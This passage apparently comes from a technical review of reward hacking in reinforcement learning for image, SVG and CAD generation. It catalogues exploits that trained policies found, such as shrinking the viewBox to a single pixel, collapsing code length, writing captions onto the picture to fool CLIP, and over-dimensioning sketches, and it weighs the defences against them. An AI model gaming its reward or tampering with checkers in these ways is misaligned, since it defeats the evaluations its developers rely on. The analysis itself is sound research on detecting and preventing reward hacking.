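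The search did not update the generator, so the trick affected only that image. A policy trained with the same question could learn to write the requested time on every clock. Policies that write vector graphics have learned a similar trick with text.

Sabour and colleagues tried two fixes. One was to lengthen the question to rule out specific ways of cheating. This worked when there were few to exclude, but with four or more conditions the search tended to get stuck on images it could not easily improve. The other was to add up the scores from several simpler questions. For the clock, they asked separately whether the hour hand was between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand was at 9, and whether the second hand was at 12.

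Writing the time on the face does not move the hands into these positions. Sabour and colleagues found the simpler questions more robust, but they report no failure rates for either fix, and each image now needs three VLM calls. At 4:45, the hour hand should be three quarters of the way from 4 to 5, but a clock with its hour hand just past 4 would also satisfy all three questions.

### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

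The penalty in Flow-GRPO changes the training objective from the reward R to

R − β D_KL

where D_KL is the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the changes that the two models would make to the picture. It depends only on the size of that difference, so it also holds back changes that would improve the image.

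Liu and colleagues report that a well-chosen penalty preserved image quality, and that the policy still reached the same reward as without it but took longer to train. They conclude that the penalty does more than stop training early. When they trained on PickScore without the penalty, the quality measures held up but the images lost their variety.

Other results are mixed. Mao and colleagues found that the penalty lowered both reward and visual quality, although their run may have been too short for the policy to catch up. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* left it out of most experiments because it slowed training, but kept it for GenEval, where performance was worse without it. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a moderate penalty reduced early hacking of PickScore and HPS when a 9-billion-parameter model trained on several rewards at once. It also improved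 the final score on GenEval2, the main target, without lowering any other final reward.

### Larger reward models

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao et al., 2025) argues that larger reward models are harder to hack. Its judge is a VLM that takes a prompt and two images and answers whether one image is better than the other. The reward is the probability that it answers "yes". During training, the policy's new image is compared with a strong image that the starting model made for the same prompt.

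They trained judges with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters and asked people whether the generated images showed the main elements of each prompt. For Seedream 3.0, an image generator from ByteDance, the score was 74.1 before reinforcement learning, 74.9 after training with the smallest judge and 84.8 with the largest. For the open model FLUX.1-dev, the three scores were 67.0, 70.7 and 73.6. These ratings are good evidence that the larger judges provided better training signals.

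The evidence about hacking is less direct. Wu and colleagues measured how much the rewards varied late in training. With the two smallest judges, the variation almost disappeared, which they interpret as the policy producing uniform, high-scoring images. With the largest judge, the rewards still varied widely, and they say this proves resistance to hacking. But a larger judge might spread its scores more widely anyway, and a policy that had found an exploit for only some prompts would also receive varied rewards. The human ratings don't settle the question, because raters checked whether the requested elements were present, not whether they were malformed. Larger judges also aren't always harder to fool. In the mathematics experiments, a 72-billion-parameter judge accepted far more empty answers than a 7-billion-parameter one.

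### Training the reward model along with the generator

Adv-GRPO updates the judge during training. Mao and colleagues use Qwen-Image, another image generator, to make eight reference images for each prompt. They take it as a sign of hacking when the policy's images score higher on average than the references, and then fine-tune the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to score the references higher and the policy's images lower. An exploit should therefore stop raising the score once the judge has learned to detect it.

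This requires references again, and assumes they are better than anything the policy should produce. The policy may also improve just by imitating Qwen-Image. To test this, Mao and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with a version of Adv-GRPO that uses DINO, a general-purpose vision model, as the judge. Evaluators preferred the Adv-GRPO images more than 70% of the time for both quality and aesthetics, so imitation alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

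The OCR reward is a fixed rule that Mao and colleagues could not train in this way, so they combined it with a CLIP measure of similarity to the reference image. The 85.3% result with the OCR reward therefore supports adding a second reward that covers what the first one misses, much as ArtifactReward does, rather than training the judge. Even with these defences, training on PickScore tended to reduce image quality compared with the original model, and training on OCR slightly reduced aesthetics.

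### Longer training

Adv-GRPO's training with PickScore lasted only 1,000 iterations, and Flow-GRPO's published results come from runs of up to 5,600 steps. No study from 2026 appears to have compared these defences over much longer runs. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that stopping training before the images collapse does not remove the cause of the hacking. *PAST* (2026) still describes reward hacking in image generation as unresolved.

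*NormGuard* (2026) lists several new methods, including Pref-GRPO, which replaces individual scores with comparisons between pairs of images. This addresses a weakness in how GRPO normalizes scores. If half the images in a group score 0.30 and the other half 0.31, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1. The policy can then learn strongly from a difference that is only noise in the judge's scores.

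Published comparisons of training methods often can't show which ones prevent reward hacking. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares Flow-GRPO with its successors mainly on GenEval, OCR accuracy and PickScore, which many of these methods also use as training rewards. A policy that learned to exploit the OCR model would still score well in that comparison.

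## Vector graphics: how rendering-based rewards were exploited

An SVG file describes a picture as a list of shapes, which a renderer turns into pixels. A red circle on a white background, for example, can be written as a white rectangle followed by a circle with a position, a radius and a colour. Unlike a grid of pixels, an SVG file can be invalid, because a coding mistake may stop the renderer from drawing anything. A developer can grade a drawing by checking whether it renders, comparing its pixels with a target image, or having a learned model score how well it fits a description. Many systems add several of these scores, which gives the model being trained several graders to exploit.

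### Scoring a drawing against an image

Rodriguez and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Rendering Feedback (RLRF). Its main task is to redraw a given image as SVG code. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 1.7 million images paired with SVG files, then trained it with GRPO on about 16,000 detailed images, generating about a million drawings.

The training software renders each rollout and compares it with the input image. The pixel term is

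R_img = 1 − (1/N) ‖I − Î‖²

where I and Î are the input and the drawing, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and N is the number of pixel values. The result cannot go below −1. With this rescaling, the formula works out as 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the correlation between the two images. A perfect copy gets 1 and an unrelated picture gets −1. A uniformly paler copy also gets 1, because the term ignores overall brightness and contrast.

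A second term makes the same comparison after an edge detector reduces both images to outlines. A third uses DreamSim, which combines three learned vision models to measure how similar two images look overall. The printed formula for this term, 1 − 2 × sim, would penalise similarity if "sim" were a similarity score, so "sim" must be a distance.

The last term depends on the length of the code. If L is the drawing's length in tokens and L_ref is the length of the reference SVG, the term is

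R_len = 1 − (max(0, L − L_ref/2) / L_ref)²

again with a minimum of −1. It discourages the policy from copying an image with thousands of tiny patches. VTracer, a conventional tracing program, had a pixel error of 4.25 on the test images, but its files were about 12,900 tokens longer than the references. Such files are hard to edit, which defeats much of the purpose of using SVG.

The total reward is a weighted sum of these terms, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another.

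### What the training achieved

RLRF reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's pixel error from 8.60 to 4.01. Another table in the paper gives 4.42 for what appears to be the same model, but with either figure, training roughly halved the error. On average, the model's drawings were about 2,800 tokens too long before training and 248 tokens too long after it. The evaluation generated five drawings per image and kept the one with the lowest pixel error.

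Pixel error was also close to the reward the policy trained on, so the table below adds two measures that were not in the reward. SSIM compares local patterns of light and dark, and higher is better. LPIPS is a learned estimate of how different two images look, and lower is better. Each cell shows the score before and after RLRF. The last three test sets contain kinds of drawing that Rodriguez and colleagues kept out of training.

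| Test set | Pixel error | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 8.60 → 4.01 | 79.40 → 89.18 | 16.58 → 9.74 |
| Emoji | 6.39 → 4.93 | 81.85 → 73.87 | 24.12 → 21.05 |
| Fonts | 7.71 → 4.73 | 88.88 → 88.11 | 10.27 → 7.36 |
| Icons | 6.16 → 7.38 | 88.34 → 81.64 | 13.37 → 12.05 |

LPIPS improved on every set, which is good evidence that the policy learned to draw better. But SSIM got worse on all three new sets, and pixel error got worse on icons. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the icon result to thin black lines, where a small shift changes many pixels. That doesn't obviously explain the larger fall in SSIM on emoji.

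### A drawing that controlled its own resolution

Rodriguez and colleagues had to fix three exploits to reach these results. They describe the exploits in an appendix but don't say how often each occurred or how much reward it earned. They trained without a penalty for drifting from the starting model because the penalty slowed learning. It might also have limited some of the exploits, but they don't report testing this.

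The first exploit used the viewBox, a setting in an SVG file that defines which rectangle of coordinates the picture shows. The training software rendered the drawing at the size given by the viewBox, then shrank the input image to match. The policy learned to write `viewBox="0 0 1 1"`, which reduced both images to a single pixel. An apple on a white background becomes a pinkish dot at that size, as does almost any drawing with a similar average colour, so the image scores were high even when the full-size drawing was poor.

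The error was in the code that prepared the images, not in the comparison formula. The code took the resolution from the output being graded. This violates the third premise of the argument for checkers, that the policy cannot alter the checker. The risk is more obvious with general-purpose code such as CadQuery scripts, but in this case the policy could alter the checker through a drawing format.

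The fix was to render every drawing at the size and proportions of the input image. This should close the loophole for good, since the policy no longer controls the resolution.

### Drawings that kept getting shorter

In the second exploit, the code for the drawings became shorter and shorter until the output was unusable. The length term in the reward was at fault, because it rises from 0.75 to 1 when the code is cut from the reference length to half that length, regardless of what the missing code drew.

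Rodriguez and colleagues say that the length term kept encouraging shorter drawings even below half the reference length. But the printed formula gives exactly 1 for every length below half, so it neither encourages nor penalises further shortening, and an empty drawing gets the maximum length reward.

The starting model probably made the problem worse. Many of its drawings were far too long, so early in training the easiest way to gain reward was to write less. If the reward had only a pixel term and a length term, weighted equally, a crude, very short drawing with a correlation of 0.6 would get 0.2 for pixels and 1 for length, a total of 1.2. A faithful drawing with a correlation of 0.95 but twice the reference length would get 0.9 and −1, a total of −0.1, so GRPO would strongly favour the crude one.

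One attempted fix gave a fixed length score of −1 to any drawing below half the reference length. Rodriguez and colleagues found it more stable to start the length term at a weight of 0.1 and raise it gradually. At the starting weight, the crude drawing in the example gets 0.3 and the faithful one gets 0.8. By the time length matters more, the policy has learned to draw and no longer tends towards very short output.

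The third premise held because this term was a simple calculation that the policy could not alter. The fourth premise failed because a short program is not necessarily efficient.

### The prompt written on the picture

The third exploit appeared when the policy had to draw from a caption alone. The reward included CLIP's measure of how well the picture matched the caption. The policy used SVG's text element to write the caption on the picture, which raised the similarity score. This is the same kind of trick as writing "4:45" on the clock, except that here training reinforced it. The fault lay in CLIP, the learned model, which scored a picture of the words as if it were a picture of what they described.

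To fix this, the software now removes text elements before rendering, and a VLM judge contributes to the reward. Removing these elements prevents the easiest exploit, but a policy could still draw letters from lines and curves. A policy asked for a stop sign also gets no credit for writing "STOP" with a text element.

The VLM judge also gave a stronger signal than CLIP, which was trained mostly on natural images and poorly suited to simple drawings. After the policy was trained on captions from Flickr30k, a set of photographs, its accuracy score on that set rose from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5. But this score came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which is closely related to the judge used in training, so the gain may partly reflect shared preferences. According to the appendix on exploits, the judge that was part of the reward was based on Qwen2.5-72B, but elsewhere in the paper the training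 judge is the 7-billion-parameter version.

Two of the three exploits therefore worked on fixed programs and one on a learned model, so fixed code needs testing before it is used as a reward. Without exploit rates, these cases don't show which kind is easier to exploit. The viewBox flaw was simple to remove once someone found it, but nobody can list everything that might mislead CLIP.

### Learned similarity behind a validity gate

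*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to draw from captions with a reward that multiplies two scores. The first is a validity gate, which is 1 if the response has the required format and renders, and 0 otherwise. The second is (1 + c)/2, where c is the similarity between the caption and the picture according to SigLIP, a model like CLIP. An optional term compares the picture with a reference image. The paper calls this reward verifiable, although only the gate is a pass-or-fail check.

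A drawing that fails to render gets a reward of 0, while a blank canvas with a similarity of 0 would still get 0.5. The difference between a poor drawing and a good one is much smaller. For example, similarities of 0.15 and 0.25 give rewards of 0.575 and 0.625. As long as some rollouts in a group fail to render, GRPO mainly trains the policy to produce something that renders, as with CAD-Coder's lenient reward. Once every rollout in a group renders, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small reward differences between drawings.

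Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, SGP-GenBench, partly to test whether specific details in drawings are correct. On prompts that combine objects, colours, positions and numbers, the average score rose from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100, though the gains were uneven.

| Model | Colours | Textures | Total number of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 7.1 | 1.7 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 84.3 | 46.0 | 63.4 |
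| GPT-4o | 62.2 | 34.3 | 85.9 |

The trained model overtook GPT-4o on colours, textures and the number of each kind of object (57.6 against 51.1), but stayed well behind on the total number of objects. The reward may explain the low score on totals, because a single similarity score for the whole caption probably changes little if a picture has six apples instead of seven. A detector-based counting reward like Flow-GRPO's would penalise the missing apple, but it would also be affected by the detector's errors.

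The similarity score also doesn't penalize extra objects. During training, the programs grew longer and the policy began adding objects the captions didn't mention, such as sprinkles on a cake or an extra surfer at the beach. Chen and colleagues regard these additions as a sign of better scene understanding, and they often make the pictures more convincing. They may also be a way to raise the similarity score, since adding a surfer makes a picture match a caption about surfboards more closely. Someone who wants an illustration of only what they described might count them as errors.

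To avoid the text shortcut, Chen and colleagues removed items about letters and text from one of their two training datasets. They also tried different similarity models as graders. When another model answered questions about the resulting drawings, training with a larger version of SigLIP scored slightly lower than training with the smaller one (0.589 against 0.596). This comparison gives no evidence that a larger grader improves training.

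### Diagrams that were too simple and code that was too long

*GVR-Coder* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to turn documents and meeting notes into diagrams. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, looks for six kinds of defect, including overlapping elements, bad connections and text that spills out of its box. The reward is max(0, 6 − N)/6, where N is the number of defects, and a diagram that does not render gets 0.

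With this reward alone, the policy learned to draw overly simple diagrams. The judge may have been scoring them correctly, because a diagram with fewer parts has fewer defects, and a title in a single box gets full marks. Learned judges can therefore have the same problem as the length term in RLRF, where the grader measures its property correctly but the property is too narrow.

Xu and colleagues added a second reward that counts the shapes in the code. This reward is 1 when the diagram has at least 80% as many shapes as the reference, and falls in proportion below that. If the reference has 50 shapes, a title in a box, with two shapes and no defects, now gets 1 + 0.05 = 1.05. A diagram with 45 shapes and two defects gets 0.67 + 1 = 1.67.

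The opposite problem appeared in image-to-SVG training. In *RefineSVG* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a draft, is shown where the rendered draft differs from the target, and revises the code once. The reward combines pixel error, similarity measured by the vision model DINOv2, and code length. Code that is missing or does not render gets a total reward of −0.5.

During training, the policy tended to add redundant elements that lengthened the code without improving the picture. These elements did not raise the visual score, so this wasn't reward hacking in the usual sense, but the visual terms did not penalise them either. The length term corrects this, but only penalises drawings whose code is more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

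The table shows each system's size term for outputs of different sizes. RLRF and RefineSVG count tokens, while GVR-Coder counts shapes.

| Size relative to reference | RLRF | RefineSVG | GVR-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

RefineSVG's version gives the policy no reason to go below the reference length, which avoids the incentive behind the collapse in RLRF. Neither of the two token-based terms penalises a drawing for being too short, so both systems depend on the image terms to penalise missing parts. GVR-Coder's term penalises too few shapes but not too many, and it counts meaningless shapes, so forty tiny dots would satisfy it. Xu and colleagues report that output lengths stayed stable during training, which suggests that the policy did not start padding its diagrams.

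RefineSVG's drawings averaged 8,910 tokens after supervised training and 634 after the full process, while pixel error fell from 0.412 to 0.060. The revision step contributed to this, so the length term was not the only cause. Drawings from a smaller version of the model averaged only 319 tokens, but their image scores still improved greatly over supervised training, so the shorter code had not simply dropped the picture's content.

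GVR-Coder's evaluation includes a useful test for reward hacking because two of its three judges did not supply the training reward. After reinforcement learning, the share of diagrams without defects rose from 57% to 65% when scored by Gemini 3 Pro, the training judge. The share rose from 58% to 64% with GPT-5.2 and from 56% to 62% with Qwen3.5-397B. Most of the improvement was therefore not specific to Gemini's scoring, although all three judges checked for the same kinds of defect.

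Neither of GVR-Coder's rewards checks whether the diagram matches the source text. A flowchart that leaves out a decision or reverses two steps can get the maximum reward of 2. Xu and colleagues tested factual accuracy separately, and designers rated the finished system slightly above Gemini 3 Pro for matching the text (9.05 against 8.89 out of 10). But the system also has a repair stage that checks diagrams against the text, so the rating doesn't show how the reward alone affected accuracy.

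### Checking the layout with a program

Some of the defects that GVR-Coder's judge looks for are simple enough for a program to measure. *GeoSVG-RL* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this for diagrams made of boxes, arrows and labels. Its model writes a layout plan, then the SVG code. A web browser renders the code because the space a label takes up depends on the font. A parser reads the positions of the shapes.

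A validity gate denies any positive reward to code that does not render. For the rest, the reward combines checks of whether:

- everything fits on the canvas
- each arrow ends close enough to the right point on a box
- each label fits inside its box with some space around it
- the arrows connect the right boxes
- the code uses simple elements such as rectangles and lines

These checks can detect an arrow that stops a few pixels short of its box, an error that would barely change a similarity score. The developer can also see which requirement failed. But several of the checks need a reference layout. Li and colleagues get their reference layouts by automatically generating the diagrams along with their descriptions, but layouts would be much harder to get for real meeting notes. A different but equally clear arrangement could also lose marks if its arrows end at different points from those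 in the reference.

The listed checks leave gaps that a policy could exploit. No term sets a minimum font size, so a policy could fit labels inside their boxes by using tiny type. The checks also don't directly penalise overlapping boxes or compare the wording of the labels with the request. A VLM judge or more checks could catch some of these faults.

Li and colleagues report large gains in arrow placement and label containment. But their evaluation measures are nearly the same as the training rewards, and the test diagrams come from the same automatic generator, so a policy that had learned to shrink its labels would also do well.

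## Engineering parts and sketches: what geometric checks miss

A reference comparison can measure a part accurately and still give almost no weight to the feature that makes it useful. For example, if a user asks for a 100 × 100 × 10 millimetre plate with a 4-millimetre hole through the centre and the policy leaves out the hole, the score may barely change.

The wall of the hole makes up about 126 of the correct part's 24,100 square millimetres of surface, or 0.52%. Every other point on the correct part also lies on the solid plate, so it adds nothing to the Chamfer distance. From a point on the hole's wall, the nearest surface of the solid plate is the top or bottom face, at most 5 millimetres away. The squared distance averages 8.3 square millimetres over the wall, and 0.52% of that is about 0.043. Measured from the plate to the part, the two small discs that cover the openings add less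 than 0.001, which brings the Chamfer distance to about 0.044 square millimetres.

If a developer scales the plate to a side of 1 and multiplies the distance by 1,000, the result is about 0.004. CAD-Judge's median on its own test set was 0.62, about 140 times as high. The comparison is rough because papers scale parts differently and sample different numbers of points. *CAD-WAM* (2026) warns that published results are not comparable for this reason. Yan and colleagues, for example, divide by the largest coordinate and multiply by 100, which would turn the same error into about 0.002. Even so, a typical CAD-Judge output could lack a hole like this one with hardly any effect on its score.

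A user could probably still bolt down a plate that is a millimetre too thick, but not one without a hole. This table compares the two errors:

| Measure | Hole missing | Plate 1 mm too thick |
|---|---|---|
| Chamfer distance | 0.044 mm² | 0.83 mm² |
| Volume overlap | 0.999 | 0.909 |
| Hausdorff distance | 5 mm | 1 mm |

The thick plate scores much worse than the other part on the first two measures, but better on the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between any point on one shape and the nearest point on the other. *TraceCAD* (2026) reports the Hausdorff distance alongside the Chamfer distance because it exposes the worst local error. But as a reward, it would give a policy no credit for fixing any other error.

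### Sampling noise and small features

The Chamfer distances above assume perfect measurement, but software compares random points on each surface. With 2,000 points per part, the number Yan and colleagues use for evaluation, two samples from the same correct plate would be about 7.6 square millimetres apart. That figure would vary between samples by more than 0.1, which is over twice what the missing hole adds to the distance. A grader that samples this sparsely can't reliably rank a plate with the hole above one without it. Any pass threshold loose enough to accept the correct plate would usually accept the solid one too.

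With 50,000 points, the variation falls to a few thousandths of a square millimetre, so the software can detect the hole. But the penalty for leaving it out is still tiny compared with the penalty for a slightly wrong thickness.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DrawScore*, derive a rule for how quickly such penalties shrink. If a local error has size s on a part of length L, its weight in the score is proportional to

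(s/L)^(k+q)

where k is 3 for a measure that compares volumes, 2 for surfaces and 1 for lines. The exponent q describes how the penalty grows with distance, and is 0 if the penalty has a fixed maximum. Volume overlap therefore has an order of 3. So does the Chamfer distance in their version, which does not square the distances. With squared distances, as in CAD-Judge, the rule gives an order of 4. If the policy leaves out a blind hole (one that stops inside the part), halving the hole's width and depth cuts the penalty to a sixteenth.

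One remedy is to compare engineering drawings. The software projects each part into front, top and right views, including hidden lines, and measures how closely the lines match. The penalty for a point at distance d from the nearest matching line is 1 − e^(−d²/2σ²), where σ is a tolerance of 0.5% of the part's diagonal. Each view's score combines the share of reference lines that the output reproduces with the share of output lines that match the reference, and the final score is the lowest of the three. The overall penalty scales linearly with the size of the hole, so halving the hole only halves the penalty.

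In the front view of the plate, the outline is 220 millimetres long and the hole adds two hidden lines of 10 millimetres each. Omitting the hole removes a twelfth of the total line length and lowers the score to about 0.96, if overlapping edges count once. The volume overlap for the same error is 0.999.

Chen and colleagues found many errors of this kind in 1,188 valid outputs from six setups of CAD-generating agents. Of the outputs with a volume overlap of at least 0.95, 18.9% scored below 0.95 on the drawings. Only 1.2% of those that scored at least 0.95 on the drawings had a volume overlap below 0.95. They also trained Qwen3.5-4B with the drawing score as a reward. The share of valid outputs rose from 75.2% to 89.5%, and every reported measure improved over supervised training, which suggests that the model was not just exploiting the score.

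The drawing comparison also misses some errors. Filling in a wheel's opening adds a lot of volume but barely changes the circles in the three views. Another reward in the same experiments compared only sharp edges, not smooth contours, and training on it lowered the drawing score.

Counting holes is another option. *EvoCAD* (2025) compares the Euler characteristic of the output with that of the reference. For a single solid, this is 2 − 2g, where g is the number of through-holes. The correct plate has a value of 0 and the plate without the hole has a value of 2, so the check detects the error however small the hole is. It doesn't detect a missing blind hole, which leaves g unchanged, or a through-hole of the wrong size or in the wrong place.

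### Sketches and design intent

These measures all compare finished shapes, but engineers also care about how a part changes when they edit it. Designers add constraints and dimensions to a part's sketch. Constraints are rules such as "these lines are parallel" or "this point is the midpoint of that line", and dimensions set a length, angle or diameter. When someone changes a dimension, a program called a constraint solver adjusts the rest of the sketch so that it still satisfies the constraints.

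The plate's outline has four corners and therefore eight coordinates. Fixing one corner determines two of them, making two edges horizontal and two vertical determines four more, and setting the width and height determines the last two, so the outline is fully constrained. Without the height, it is under-constrained, and the top edge can move when someone edits another part of the sketch. If the designer sets the height on both the left and right edges, the outline is over-constrained, because the second dimension either repeats the first or contradicts it.

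The solver treats the constraints as equations in the sketch's n parameters. The sketch is fully constrained when the Jacobian matrix, which records how each equation changes with each parameter, has rank n − r, where r is the number of independent ways the whole sketch can still move or turn as one piece.

Design intent is how the designer expects the part to behave when someone edits it. Suppose a plate is 100 millimetres wide with a hole at its centre, and a user widens it to 120 millimetres by moving its right edge. If the sketch constrains the hole to the plate's centre, the hole moves to the new centre. If the sketch instead places the hole 50 millimetres from the left edge, the hole ends up 10 millimetres off centre. Before the edit, both sketches build the same part, so they cannot be distinguished by comparing shapes or images.

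### Training with a constraint solver

In *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (2025), Casey, Zhang and colleagues at the CAD software company Autodesk used a solver as a checker for this problem. They trained a model to add constraints and dimensions to a finished drawing. They used about 2.8 million sketches by real designers, only 8.27% of which were fully constrained.

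The solver in Autodesk Fusion reports which lines and points are fully constrained, and whether the sketch is over-constrained or has no solution. It also returns the adjusted drawing. Casey and colleagues divide the canvas into a 4 × 4 grid and call a sketch unstable if anything moves into a different cell. The test is coarse, and they found visibly distorted sketches that passed it.

For a valid sketch, the reward is the share of curves that are fully constrained plus the share of points that are, minus 0.25 if the sketch is unstable. An over-constrained or unsolvable sketch gets −1, and other failures get −0.5. The reward depends only on how the sketch behaves in the solver, so it needs no reference. Casey and colleagues chose not to compare the model's constraints with the original designer's because many different sets are equally valid and most of the originals were incomplete.

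The researchers first fine-tuned the model on sketches that passed every test, then compared five ways of using the solver's feedback. Expert iteration samples eight answers per sketch, keeps the fully constrained ones and trains the model to imitate them. The other four were DPO, GRPO and two related reinforcement learning methods, RLOO and ReMax. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group, while ReMax compares it with the reward for the model's most likely answer. "Passes all tests" in this table means that the first answer was fully constrained, solvable, stable and not over-constrained.

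| Training | Fully constrained | Passes all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.87% | 8.53% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.24% | 33.32% |
| DPO | 64.91% | 59.38% |
| Expert iteration | 71.70% | 64.09% |
| ReMax | 79.84% | 62.74% |
| GRPO | 91.59% | 81.49% |
| RLOO | 93.05% | 83.57% |

The solver typically took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per sketch, about as long as the estimated VLM call for CADFusion, but it ran on CPUs instead of GPUs. One training pass through the data took about three days on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. Running the solver and converting the model's output for it took roughly half of that time.

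### Fully constrained in the wrong way

RLOO's high score came partly from an exploit in which the policy learned to avoid the penalty for instability by adding dimensions almost everywhere. A wrong constraint can distort a drawing, for example by forcing two slanted lines to be parallel, but a dimension can't because the solver fills in its value from the existing drawing. The policy's sketches averaged 19.5 dimensions and 6.7 constraints. They were fully constrained, but resizing one might mean changing many separate numbers.

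Casey and colleagues added two penalties, one for the total number of constraints and dimensions relative to the size of the sketch, and one for the share that were dimensions. Sketches then averaged 3.7 dimensions and 11.5 constraints. The share of sketches that were fully constrained fell from 93.05% to 72.79%, and the share that were stable fell from 89.16% to 82.83%.

Five professional designers then compared pairs of answers for 30 sketches and chose the constraints they would use. Each method appeared in 600 comparisons.

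| Training | Fully constrained | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | 71.70% | 73% |
| RLOO with the two penalties | 72.79% | 64% |
| DPO | 64.91% | 63% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.24% | 40% |
| RLOO | 93.05% | 10% |

The method with the highest solver score ranked last with the designers. It lost 83% of its comparisons with the supervised model its training started from. This counts as reward hacking even under Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter definition. The solver's output was correct, since the sketches were fully constrained.

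Expert iteration used the same solver and did best. It only filtered the model's own answers, in two rounds, so the model probably stayed closer to the human sketches it had learned from. But the study was small, and the designers judged still images. Casey and colleagues had also removed unstable sketches, and nobody measured what happens when a designer edits a dimension.

In an early attempt in the same project, Casey and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the solver's results and used its predictions as the reward. The policy exploited the reward model's errors, and the predicted score rose steadily while the share of fully constrained curves fell. They attribute this to a lack of varied training examples, especially of over-constrained sketches, which left the reward model unable to score the policy's new combinations accurately. Using the real solver removed those prediction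 errors, but the policy could still earn a high reward for sketches that were fully constrained but not useful.

### Adding a judge's opinion

Several CAD systems add a language model's judgment to the geometric score. CAD-RL, which Niu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intent to Execution*, trained to write CadQuery scripts, uses the reward

R = R_exec × (λ_geom R_geom + λ_eval R_eval)

where R_exec is a validity gate (1 or 0), R_geom is the volume overlap with the reference, and the two λs are weights. R_eval is a score from GPT-4o for how well the code fits the request. The prompt tells GPT-4o to deduct heavily for two errors that were common after supervised training: building a feature in the wrong frame of reference, and assigning a value to the wrong parameter.

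Niu and colleagues argue that the median Chamfer distance misses small but critical structural errors, and they prefer volume overlap as a stricter measure. But the plate without its hole still has an overlap of 0.999, so nearly all of the penalty would have to come from GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o is well placed to detect the error because a missing hole in CadQuery is often a missing line of code, but flattering comments in the code could also sway its score.

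On plain-language requests, reinforcement learning raised the average overlap from 63.9% to 72.3%, and the share of scripts that ran from 94.66% to 99.63%. Niu and colleagues did not train a version without GPT-4o's score in the reward, and they measured only geometry and whether the code ran. The results therefore don't show whether the judge corrected any errors that the geometric checks missed. GPT-4o also helped write the dataset's descriptions and correct its reference code, so the judge and the references may share some mistakes.

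*TOOLCAD* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses human judgments more directly. Its model builds a part by calling one CAD tool at a time, and the CAD program returns whether each call succeeded. The researchers trained a reward model on runs that people had labelled by checking the finished parts by eye. The reward model takes the request and the full record of tool calls and outputs whether the part is complete. A person can notice a missing hole that barely affects the distance, but the reward model has to detect the same fault from the tool calls alone. During training it also has to score new runs from a changing policy, the situation in which Autodesk's reward model failed.

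### A critique trained on geometry

In RA-CAD, the policy itself reviews its code after each attempt. The review prompt covers much of what a geometric distance misses, including missing or redundant features, the size and position of features, wall thickness and unexpected gaps. In one example, the first attempt lacked a cylinder, and the second added the circle needed to make it.

The reward depends only on the final part's distance and F1 scores, not on the reviews themselves. For the 100-millimetre plate, restoring the missing hole would improve the distance term by about 0.00002. It has a much larger effect through the F1 term, adding about 0.033 to the reward if the hole is the only circle in the reference. But the F1 term only compares the numbers of lines, arcs and circles, so a hole of the wrong diameter or in the wrong corner adds the same amount. Nothing in the reward measures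 wall thickness separately, so training does little to reinforce careful review of it.

To find out what each part of the training contributed, Yan and colleagues trained one version with reviewing frozen and another with code writing frozen. Training both gave an average distance of 29.04, compared with 32.72 and 36.97 for the two partly frozen versions. The paper's table and text differ on which of those two had the worse geometry, so the experiment doesn't show whether better reviews or better code improved the shape more.

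The review prompt includes "design intent", but the term there means matching the description. The reviewer doesn't change a dimension to see how the part responds.

### Properties a program could measure

Better checkers could catch many of the faults that these systems leave to a judge. A program can read the diameter and position of every cylindrical surface from the geometry kernel to confirm that the plate has one 4-millimetre hole in the right place. To measure wall thickness, it can trace lines inward from many points on the surface and record how far each one travels before leaving the solid. To check clearance, it can place the part beside its mating part and compute the smallest gap between them.

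Each check requires information such as a minimum thickness or a model of the neighbouring part, and a short request such as "a mounting plate for a motor" contains neither. Mallis and colleagues use a language model to write tests from the prompt, but these tests can supply numbers such as the minimum thickness only when the prompt states or implies them.

A program could also test some of a sketch's design intent. It could change each dimension by 10%, rerun the solver, and check whether the sketch still has a solution and whether chosen relationships, such as symmetry, still hold. Many of RLOO's over-dimensioned sketches would probably fail, because changing one length would leave many others fixed at their old values.

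The designer still has to choose the relationships. If the hole holds a shaft that must stay centred in the plate, it should move when the plate gets wider. If it lines up with a bolt on a frame that meets the plate's left edge, it should stay 50 millimetres from that edge. Casey and colleagues' penalty on dimensions favours constraints, so it tends to favour the centred version, which would be wrong for the frame. A checker can enforce either rule once the designer has chosen it, but it can't infer the right one from the plate's shape.

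## Validators, unit tests and proof checkers: when the deterministic checker is exploited

A checker can fail as a reward in three ways. It may have a bug that makes it accept outputs that break its own rule. It may apply its rule correctly, but the rule may cover too little of what the user wants. Or the policy may be able to change the result by tampering with the checker, its files or its inputs. Each failure undermines a different assumption behind using checkers as rewards, and each needs a different fix.

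### Bugs that accept wrong outputs

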